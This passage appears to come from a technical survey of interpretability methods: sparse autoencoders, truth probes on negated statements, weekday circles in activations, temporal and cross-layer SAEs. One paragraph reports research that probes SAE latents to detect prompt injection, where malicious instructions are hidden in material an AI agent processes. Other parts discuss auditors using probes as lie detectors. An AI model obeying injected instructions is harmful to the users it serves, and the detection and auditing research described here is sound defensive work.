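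SAEs had a smaller role in the study. Zhou and colleagues applied existing SAEs to the outputs of Llama's MLP layers and picked the latents that contributed most to the difference between the right and wrong answers. They inspected about 50 latents for each of roughly 20 prompts. For eight of the prompts, they found a total of 13 latents that promoted suitable answers. For the others, either the latents were uninterpretable or the effect came from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

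Even the interpretable latents did not represent negation itself. One promoted "metal" and "silver" for "not gases at room temperature", and another promoted "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that are not open source. An auditor who saw these latents without the prompts would reasonably label them "metals" and "Windows", and would have no reason to connect them with "not".

Suppression is even harder to find in a dictionary. It is a step in the computation that lowers the scores of certain words, so the model need not have a latent for "not Europe". The words that the inspected latents suppressed most were mostly uninterpretable. To find suppression, an auditor would have to examine how the model's components change its output, as Zhou and colleagues did with attention.

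### Truth probes and negated sentences

Negation can also reverse the output of a probe. Researchers have trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reported that some of these probes failed on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines this failure layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

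The probes were scored with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On affirmative statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they worked well on both kinds of statement.

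An AUROC of 0 means that the activations contain the right information but the probe reads it backwards. Two directions, which Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, can explain how this happens. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

x ≈ m + t g + t s d

where m is an average activation, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g represents truth in general, and d represents truth in a way that reverses under negation.

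For affirmative statements, the part that depends on truth is t(g + d), so a probe trained on them points roughly along g + d. For negated statements, that part is t(g − d), and the probe's score for it is

t (g + d) · (g − d) = t (‖g‖² − ‖d‖²)

The probe works if g is longer than d. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if d is longer, the score has the wrong sign.

The measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this account. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated. In the early layers, the model seems to represent whether Paris and France belong together but has not yet applied the "not". An auditor using a layer 7 probe as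 a lie detector would therefore tend to accept the statement "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

The formula also explains why it helps to train on both kinds of statement. Training on affirmative statements moves the probe towards g + d, training on negated ones moves it towards g − d, and the average of the two is g. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already reported that training on statements together with their opposites made probes generalise better, and that including sentences with "not" improved results on other negated sentences. Its probes also generalised better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly proposed that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

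Choosing a later layer is another repair, but a probe that works on negated statements may still not predict what the model will answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the answers of six open language models, before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, for statements with and without negation. Several models still answered poorly before the additional training, which corrected most of this failure. By the middle layers, the correction was at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. The same truth probe could therefore score almost perfectly on two versions of a model even if only one uses that information when it answers.

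## Days of the week: concepts that need more than one direction

Several language models place the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. A circle needs at least two directions, and neither means much alone, so a tool that returns one direction at a time can return parts of the week without showing that they form a cycle. The two truth directions, by contrast, can be read separately, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether its parts belong together.

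### Finding circles in a dictionary

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) nevertheless used SAEs to find the circle, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They reasoned that an SAE would cover a two-dimensional concept with many latents with similar directions. So they grouped the latents of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

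Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, one had the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others had the same arrangement for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The points usually varied most along another direction, a kind of intensity that set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues call a concept irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active at the same time. A flat plot is not enough to show that a concept is irreducible. Latitude and longitude also fill a plane, but if they vary independently, they can be treated as two concepts. Dog breeds might take up many directions, but if only one breed is active at a time, each can be a separate concept.

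They measured this with two scores. The first is how much knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, at the rotation where it does so least. The second is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line. A circle scores high on the first, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, and low on the second, because no line passes near many of the points. They ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the scores that favors this pattern, and the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

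### Friday plus four days

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because going past Sunday leads back to Monday. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k at the point

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Friday is day 4, so its angle is 205.7° and its coordinates are about (−0.90, −0.43). Moving four days forward is a rotation by another 205.7°. The total is 411.4°, which is the same as 51.4° after a full turn, and 51.4° is Tuesday. The standard formulas for adding angles a and b give the same answer in coordinates:

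cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78

Each new coordinate depends on both old ones. A latent that held only the first coordinate would not be enough, because Thursday's is also −0.90, and four days after Thursday is Monday, not Tuesday. A latent active only for Friday would identify the day, but its activity would not show that Saturday comes next, because that information is in how the seven directions are arranged.

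Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The prompts paired every day with every interval up to a week, and every month with every interval up to a year.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic.

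In the other two models, the researchers trained a probe to find the circle in the activation at the day's token. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of it to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. Tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle suggested that the angle encodes the day.

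The circle from the SAE worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation around this circle put the new answer's raw score an average of 2.01 above the old answer's, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. The SAE's circle worked better than the fitted one in other layers. At layer 6, the SAE's circle gave a lead of 2.32, while the circle fitted to layer 8 activations had almost no effect.

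### Llama adds in base ten

The angle therefore encodes which day the model counts from, but the model does not have to count by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February.

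The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. The researchers located the directions that hold the result at layer 18 and copied their contents from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the tests that copied from months to addition, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never a month. The researchers could reliably detect the weekday or month circle at the final token only from around layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

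The model also needs several directions to represent the sum itself. Feucht and colleagues found the sum on a set of circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On the circle of period 10, the number 14 has the same position as 4, and on the circle of period 20 the two are opposite each other. Only 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of those in its MLP, perform most of the calculation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. An auditor who found the month circle and assumed that the model rotated around it would look for the calculation in the wrong place.

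### Seven points or a continuous ring

It is also doubtful whether the space between two days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a clock running through the week. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise reported that distances along such curves match changes in a model's output. (A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept varies.)

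Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, challenged this reading with experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved a Llama activation around the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Moving the activation at layer 28, near the output, changed the behaviour smoothly, but a change in the activation there translates almost directly into a change in the scores for words.

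The researchers also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. Clock times shifted a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a move of the same length along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly pulled the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the days, rather than into the gap between them.

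The order of the days is therefore real, but the ring may be an artefact of drawing a line through seven separate points. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are unusually likely to behave this way because there are only seven of them, and that a concept such as colour might not. Whether a concept is continuous affects how to judge an SAE. A dictionary with one latent for each day describes seven separate states well and loses only their order, but if the concept is continuous, it also misses everything in between.

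### How an SAE breaks up a curve

SAEs tend to produce separate latents for the days because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary describes the weekday circle with latents along its two axes. A latent can only add its direction, not subtract it, so the SAE needs four latents, two for each axis. Friday needs a strength of 0.90 on one latent and 0.43 on another, for a total penalty of 1.33λ. A latent that points straight at Friday needs a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ, so the SAE can lower its loss by learning one such latent for each day.

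For a continuous curve, this process has no natural end. If one latent may be active at a time and N of them are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the worst-placed point is 180°/N from the nearest latent, and the smallest possible error there is sin(180°/N). That is 0.43 for 7 latents, 0.22 for 14 and 0.04 for 70. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version:

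number of latents ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here d is the number of dimensions the concept occupies, k is how many latents may be active at once (with k smaller than d), t is the length of the concept's activations, ε is the largest error allowed, and C does not depend on ε. With k = 1, halving ε doubles this minimum if d = 2 and multiplies it by eight if d = 4. The proof applies only to activations that fill a continuous range of directions, so it does not cover seven isolated points.

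If k is at least d, d latents are enough to rebuild the concept exactly. But Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that the standard sparsity penalty can favour extra latents, for the same reason that using one Friday latent incurs a smaller penalty than using two axes. Their result does not cover TopK, which has no such penalty.

In Mistral 7B, 77 SAE latents responded to the names of months, and the 12 most important accounted for only 28% of the total activity. SASA, a different kind of SAE, limits how many groups of directions are active instead of how many single latents. This removes the sparsity penalty's incentive to split a concept, while a separate penalty discourages a group from using more directions than it needs. One SASA group contained all twelve months, arranged in a ring. In tests on GPT-2, SASA showed less absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately. *Structuring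 Sparsity* (2026) applied a similar idea to image models and recovered concepts that typically had two to four dimensions.

Under the strict definition, a standard SAE cannot find a circle, because no single latent can represent one. Several latents together can preserve the circle, but an auditor then has to recognise that they belong together.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, worked out what such a set of latents could look like.

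| Pattern | Which latents are active along the curve | How they depend on one another |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small set everywhere, with changing strengths | They tend to be active together |
| Shattering | Different latents on different stretches | One being active makes the others less likely |
| Dilution | Many overlapping latents, with no small set sufficient | Some of each |

Capture would be the easiest to interpret, since the strengths of a few latents would trace out the whole curve. On synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when k was about 4. A smaller k shattered the shapes, and a larger k diluted them.

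The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The explained share kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so the SAEs had mostly diluted the curves.

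Most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for all years with the same last digit and others that indicated the decade. A person could label each of these latents correctly without suspecting that together they place a year on a continuous curve. Changing a single latent may also push the activation off this curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as a reason why steering models with single latents often works poorly.

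They offer a similar explanation for dictionaries that change from one training run to the next, since many different sets of latents can cover the same curve. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even if activations vary along a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs with k of at least 2 can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these SAEs can use directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A perfect reconstruction therefore does not show that the latents are the network's concepts.

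### Putting the pieces back together

To recognise a curve, an auditor must be able to tell which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle using cosine similarity, but this measure can fail. If an SAE captures a circle with two axes, those axes are at right angles, so they look unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures on the three most important latents for each of three concepts (days, colours and temperature), and cosine similarity did not separate the concepts. The two results are compatible because neighbouring latents on a finely divided circle point in similar directions, so a chain of neighbours can link the whole circle even if the latents at its ends point in different directions.

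Measures based on which latents are active together did better. One of the two best came from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It sets sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly latents i and j affect each other's chances of being active, given the other latents. A latent for Monday and one for Tuesday should have a strongly negative J, because a token rarely refers to both days. The method groups latents that have a strongly positive or strongly negative J with each other.

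Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, this regrouping recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. However, Bhalla and colleagues consider such regrouping unreliable because many latents respond to parts of several concepts. A person also has to work out what varies along each group.

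### The shape each design assumes

How an SAE divides a concept also depends on its design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the arrangement of concepts that each common encoder suits.

| Design | Where a latent can be active | Concepts it suits | Can use more latents for complex concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest | Yes |
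| TopK | Within a range of angles | Those that differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions | No |

All of these designs can isolate a single day. Friday scores 1 when projected onto its own direction and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. Friday is also the closest day to that direction in angle. The designs differ in how they divide the space around the days. Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent responded most strongly at each point near Llama's weekday circle, and found that TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while standard SAEs divided it with straight boundaries.

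TopK SAEs have a separate problem because they activate the same number of latents, k, for every input. A k that suits a one-dimensional concept is too small for a six-dimensional one, while a k large enough for six dimensions splits the one-dimensional concept into redundant pieces. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that changing an SAE's design can reveal some concepts and hide others. So when several SAEs fail to find a concept, an auditor has stronger evidence that it is absent if their designs differ than if they are the same.

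### When common curves use up the dictionary

A curve that uses many latents could also leave too few for other concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled an SAE as a fixed number of latents, N, divided among concepts to minimise the total loss. They assumed that the i-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α), so a larger α makes rare concepts rarer.

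If every concept is a simple direction that is either present or absent, each needs one latent, and an SAE with N latents finds the N most common concepts. Suppose instead that each concept is a curve whose loss falls as n^−β when it gets n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found still grows in proportion to N. But if β is smaller, extra latents for common curves reduce the loss more than a first latent for a rare concept, and

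number of concepts found ∝ N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about 6.3 times as many concepts. Even one curve can greatly reduce the number of concepts found. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a curve and β was well below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts. It missed the others, although each would have needed only one latent.

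Whether this happens in real models depends on the shape of their curves. In small experiments, ReLU SAEs spread dozens of latents around a perfect circle before the loss levelled off. When the distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off with far fewer latents. The circles in GPT-2 do vary in radius, which suggests the problem is less likely there, but Michaud and colleagues don't know α or β for any real network and leave the question open.

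### What SAEs leave unexplained

All this concerns the part of an activation that an SAE manages to rebuild. The rest is the error that Engels, Smith and Tegmark found to be partly predictable in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, their linear map is a matrix B:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains. R² for the error vector ranged from 15% to 72%, as given earlier. The size of the error was much easier to predict, with an R² between 70% and 95%. The tokens that a small SAE rebuilt badly were mostly the same ones that larger SAEs rebuilt badly.

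What remains after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction is the nonlinear part:

nonlinear share = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

By comparing SAEs of different widths (numbers of latents) at about the same sparsity, the researchers divided the unexplained variation further.

| Part of the error | Can a linear map predict it? | As the dictionary widens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concepts | Yes | Shrinks |
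| Other linear error | Yes | Appears to remain |
| Nonlinear error | No | Roughly constant in the middle layers |

The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain because it comes from extending a fitted curve to dictionary sizes that nobody has trained. The nonlinear error in the last row stayed constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one. In some other layers, it seemed to fall a little as dictionaries grew.

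Both the linear and the nonlinear error affect the model. Running it on reconstructions instead of the original activations makes its predictions worse, which raises its loss. When the researchers restored either error at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the error restored.

The nonlinear error is harder to interpret. The researchers chose an SAE whose two kinds of error were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each kind. The one trained on nonlinear error left about 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of how well a description predicted their activity. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered concepts.

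### Hidden concepts, noise or the SAE's own mistakes

Circles and other multi-dimensional concepts do not necessarily account for the constant part. A circle lies in a plane, and projecting an activation onto a plane is a linear operation. If an SAE missed the weekday circle altogether, and no other concepts overlapped with the circle's plane, B could predict the whole loss, so the circle would count as linear error.

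When an SAE breaks a circle into pieces, by contrast, the error rises and falls between one latent and the next. No linear map can reproduce this pattern, so the error would be nonlinear. But it should also shrink as the SAE uses more latents for the circle. In the calculation above, going from 7 latents to 14 halved the worst error. Such errors would stay constant only if wider SAEs used their extra latents elsewhere. Curved concepts could contribute to the constant part of the error in this way, but that part is not direct evidence of them.

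Noise is the second candidate. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested how it would show up by using an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They ran these through the SAE again and added random noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. They then checked which part of the estimated error tracked the noise.

| Noise added to | Correlation with persistent linear error | Correlation with nonlinear error |
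|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Noise in the network's activations mostly ends up in the linear part, and the SAE's mistakes mostly end up in the nonlinear part. This is the best evidence on the question, but it depends on the artificial data. On activations built from random directions instead of an SAE's own, the method misjudged the error even without added noise.

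Apparent noise may also be information. A sparse code suits concepts that are rarely present, but an activation may also contain concepts that are nearly always present. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) studied dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. They often came in opposite pairs, and some tracked a token's position in the text or its context. When the researchers removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained new SAEs, few dense latents appeared, so they reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training.

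The remaining possible explanation is the SAE's own error. An encoder computes its code in a single step, and the code may be worse than the best one the dictionary allows. Mencattini and colleagues call this difference the amortisation gap. In synthetic tests, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that more training data did not close the gap, although the recovery score of a method that solves for each activation's code separately rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with 1,000 examples. An error that more training data does not remove could explain a constant remainder.

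But when Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried a stronger encoder on Gemma, searching for a better code for each activation with the same dictionary and number of active latents, the total unexplained variation fell by only 3 to 5% and the nonlinear part barely changed. A poor encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless the greedy search also missed much better codes. The mistakes could instead come from the dictionary, whose directions may be slightly wrong, or from a limit on active latents that is too strict for some activations. Neither test distinguishes these possibilities from the effect of breaking up curves.

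*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) studied SAEs trained only on clinical text. On Gemma 2 9B, they left less error than general-purpose SAEs, but a larger fraction of it was nonlinear. Training on clinical text evidently recovered linear concepts that the general-purpose SAEs had missed, but helped less with the nonlinear error. Training grouped SAEs such as SASA on the same activations would test the multi-dimensional explanation more directly. If much of the nonlinear error comes from SAEs splitting curves into pieces, it should fall when a whole curve can fit into one group.

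## Topics and events spread over many tokens or layers

An SAE can miss a concept, even one with a single direction, if the concept is only weakly present at each token. Sarcasm, or the stage a story has reached, may affect hundreds of activations, each only slightly. A concept can also be spread over layers, with each layer contributing part of it.

### A signal too weak to see at one token

Suppose a model shifts its activations along some direction whenever a text is sarcastic. The projection onto that direction has a mean of 0 in ordinary text and 0.3 in sarcastic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A latent with a threshold of 2 is active on 2.3% of ordinary tokens and 4.5% of sarcastic ones. If half the tokens are sarcastic, even the best threshold classifies only 56% of them correctly.

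Over 100 tokens, the signal becomes clear. If the noise is independent from token to token, the standard error of the mean projection is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the expected mean in sarcastic text is 3 standard errors above zero. But this works well only if the averaging comes before the threshold:

| Rule for flagging a 100-token passage | Ordinary passages flagged | Sarcastic passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
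| The mean projection is above 0.2 | 2.3% | 84% |
| The latent is active on at least six tokens | 2.7% | 29% |

No tool that processes one token at a time can detect sarcasm here. Learning the direction would also do little to reduce an SAE's training loss, since the shift accounts for only about 2% of the variation along it.

In a real model, the noise may be correlated across tokens. If the correlation were 0.1 between every pair of tokens, the standard error would be 0.33, and the shift would be less than one standard error. But the model may also do the averaging itself. An attention head that attends equally to the last 100 tokens passes their average to the current one, much as DINOv2 gathers properties of the whole image into its registers. An ordinary SAE could then find the concept at that token.

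### Averaging before the threshold

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on activations from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over each turn in a conversation. In one turn, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active latents of the turn-averaged SAE included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. For an ordinary SAE, the researchers summed each latent's activity over the turn and took the top 128. These included latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for errors. The researchers picked this example by hand to show the contrast, and the ordinary SAE may have had a latent for errors outside the top 128.

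Averaging also discards the differences between tokens. The table shows the squared reconstruction error divided by the activations' squared size, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

In the nested design, half of the latents must be able to rebuild the turn's average, while all of them together rebuild each token. On each measure, this design came close to whichever of the other two designs did better. It also had a latent for incorrect answers.

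The lost detail can greatly affect the model's performance. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on a robot-control model that normally completed 93.8% of its tasks. Replacing the activations in one part of the model with reconstructions of each token reduced this to 83.6%, while using reconstructions from averages reduced it to 8.9%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of turns. This raised the share of latents that represented meaning rather than wording from 17.2% to 34.8%. They also looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. When they removed cue words such as "wait" from the test passages, the latent from the averaged SAE still detected 66% of cases, while those from two per-token SAEs detected under 5%. But they had selected the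 latents using passages that contained the cues, so the per-token SAEs may have had better latents that this selection missed.

Another version trained the SAE to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage, which rewards encoding information that the two passages share. Its codes were the best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. They ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best per-token SAE.

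All of these methods need a span that roughly matches the tokens where the concept is present. If only 25 of the 100 tokens in the earlier example are sarcastic, the mean shifts by 0.075, or 0.75 standard errors. An average over just those 25 tokens would be 1.5 standard errors from zero, but the researcher would have to know which tokens to average.

### The assumption that tokens are independent

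Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that an SAE's token-by-token loss amounts to an assumption that tokens are independent. In Bayesian statistics, a penalty corresponds to the negative logarithm of a prior probability, so adding penalties means multiplying probabilities:

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

Here zₜ is the SAE's code at token t. This prior would suit a text in which the concepts at each token are independent of those at the next and the typical number of active concepts stays constant.

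In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, up to about 80% of the variation in an activation lay along directions found in the 100 or fewer activations before it. The number of dimensions that activations occupied also grew steadily with position in the text, so a limit on active latents that suits the beginning may be too strict later.

An SAE can learn a latent that stays active throughout a passage, although its loss does not reward continuity across tokens. When attention has copied a topic into every activation, an ordinary SAE that misses the topic has failed to pick out information that was present in each of its inputs.

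Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ Dpₜ + Dnₜ

An attention layer computes pₜ, the predictable part, from earlier activations. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes nₜ, the new part, from what remains. Only nₜ has to be sparse. (In the 2026 conference version of *Priors in Time*, they call the method Temporal SAE, which is also the name of a different method described below.)

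They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text, its reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as a BatchTopK SAE's. They also separated the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing components and measured how similar each code was to these components, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
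| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The predictable part scores high partly because it is a mixture of earlier activations, which tends to change slowly whatever the text. A test on 50 synthetic stories is more informative. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens came from the same event than from different events. The codes of ordinary SAEs had low similarity in both cases.

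The second test used word sequences generated by a random walk on a small network of words, so the links between words existed only in that text. Lubana and colleagues changed the last word's representation to that of another word and checked whether the model's next prediction followed the network's links. This worked for four of the nine words when they used the predictable part, and for none when they used any other code.

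Temporal Feature Analysis may still capture a concept without anyone recognising it. The predictable part of its code is not sparse, and Lubana and colleagues applied the usual labelling methods only to the new part. An auditor could therefore see that a story had moved to a new event but not get a short list of latents describing it.

### Latents that last

Temporal SAEs keep a sparse code for slow-changing information. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserved 20% of the latents for high-level concepts and added a training term for them. In simplified form, the term for text i is

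−log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

where zᵢ is the high-level code at one token of text i, zᵢ′ is the code at the token before it, and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over all texts in the training batch. The term is small when neighbouring tokens have similar codes and tokens from different texts do not. Without the comparison to other texts, high-level latents that never changed would satisfy it.

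On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variation in activations, the same as an SAE with a similar split but without the extra term. Its high-level latents changed less from token to token (0.10 against 0.15 on the researchers' measure). Across all latents, the difference was only 0.13 against 0.14, so the term seems mostly to have sorted slow-changing information into the high-level latents.

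The distance between the compared tokens affects which concepts end up in that group. In an experiment on a smaller model, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random token fewer than 25 places back instead of with its neighbour. Small probes on the latents were then 11 percentage points better at identifying which exam question a token came from, and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. Der and colleagues point out that latents for high-level concepts often activate at scattered positions, which the extra term discourages.

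Instead of choosing a span, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training set one for each latent. They had noticed that after an ordinary latent is active, later activations keep a raised projection onto its direction, for a time that varies between latents. Their SAE therefore carries each latent's activity forward:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the latent's usual activity at token t, and hₜ is the value that the decoder uses. Training sets λ separately for each latent. With λ = 0.5, old activity halves at every token, and with λ = 0.99, it takes about 69 tokens to halve. Most latents learned short timescales and a few learned long ones. Slow latents were harder to describe from their most active examples. On Gemma 2 2B, their average score was 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast latents.

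Luo and colleagues tested the method on prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will process. They ran transcripts of agents through Gemma 2 2B and trained linear probes at the end of the suspect material. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs gave the best detection there, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens. The slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal.

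Part of this signal may come from the SAE's own memory, because hₜ retains old activity even if Gemma no longer represents the injection. When the researchers asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred, moving its activation along directions from the slow latents changed its answer more than moving it along directions from the other SAEs. Gemma can therefore use the slow-latent directions, but this does not show that it was still using them to retain information about the injection.

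These methods would differ in how well they could detect the faint sarcasm in the earlier example:

| Method | How it combines tokens | Could it detect the sarcasm? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or passage averages | Averages, then applies a threshold | Yes | The concept fills most of the span |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Mixes earlier activations | In principle | Earlier tokens predict the concept |
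| Temporal SAE | Compares tokens during training only | No | Nearby tokens share high-level concepts |
| Persistent SAE | Applies a threshold, then averages | Weakly | Each latent's activity fades at a fixed rate |

### One concept in many layers

Because layers only add to activations, a concept that appears at layer 5 is often still present at layer 10. If each layer has its own SAE, every SAE from layer 5 to layer 10 then needs a latent for that concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two concepts combine into a third over several layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents for the three concepts, and an auditor would have to work out which were copies.

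Several layers can also each compute part of a concept. An SAE trained on one layer's output would find only that layer's part. An SAE trained on the running sum after those layers could find the whole concept.

Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders, which use one code for all layers:

z = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

Here xₗ is the activation at layer l, with all layers taken from the same token. Each latent has a single strength but a separate direction for each layer, so it can represent a concept whose direction changes between layers. In an 18-layer model, the directions drifted substantially, even between layers where a latent remained strong. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

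It is less clear that crosscoder latents combine information from many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. They set one layer's activation to zero at a time and measured Sₗ, the relative change in a latent's activity. They then calculated

coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (largest Sₗ)

which is 1 if a latent depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. The average was only about 2, although the lengths of the latents' directions, put through the same formula, gave more than 7.

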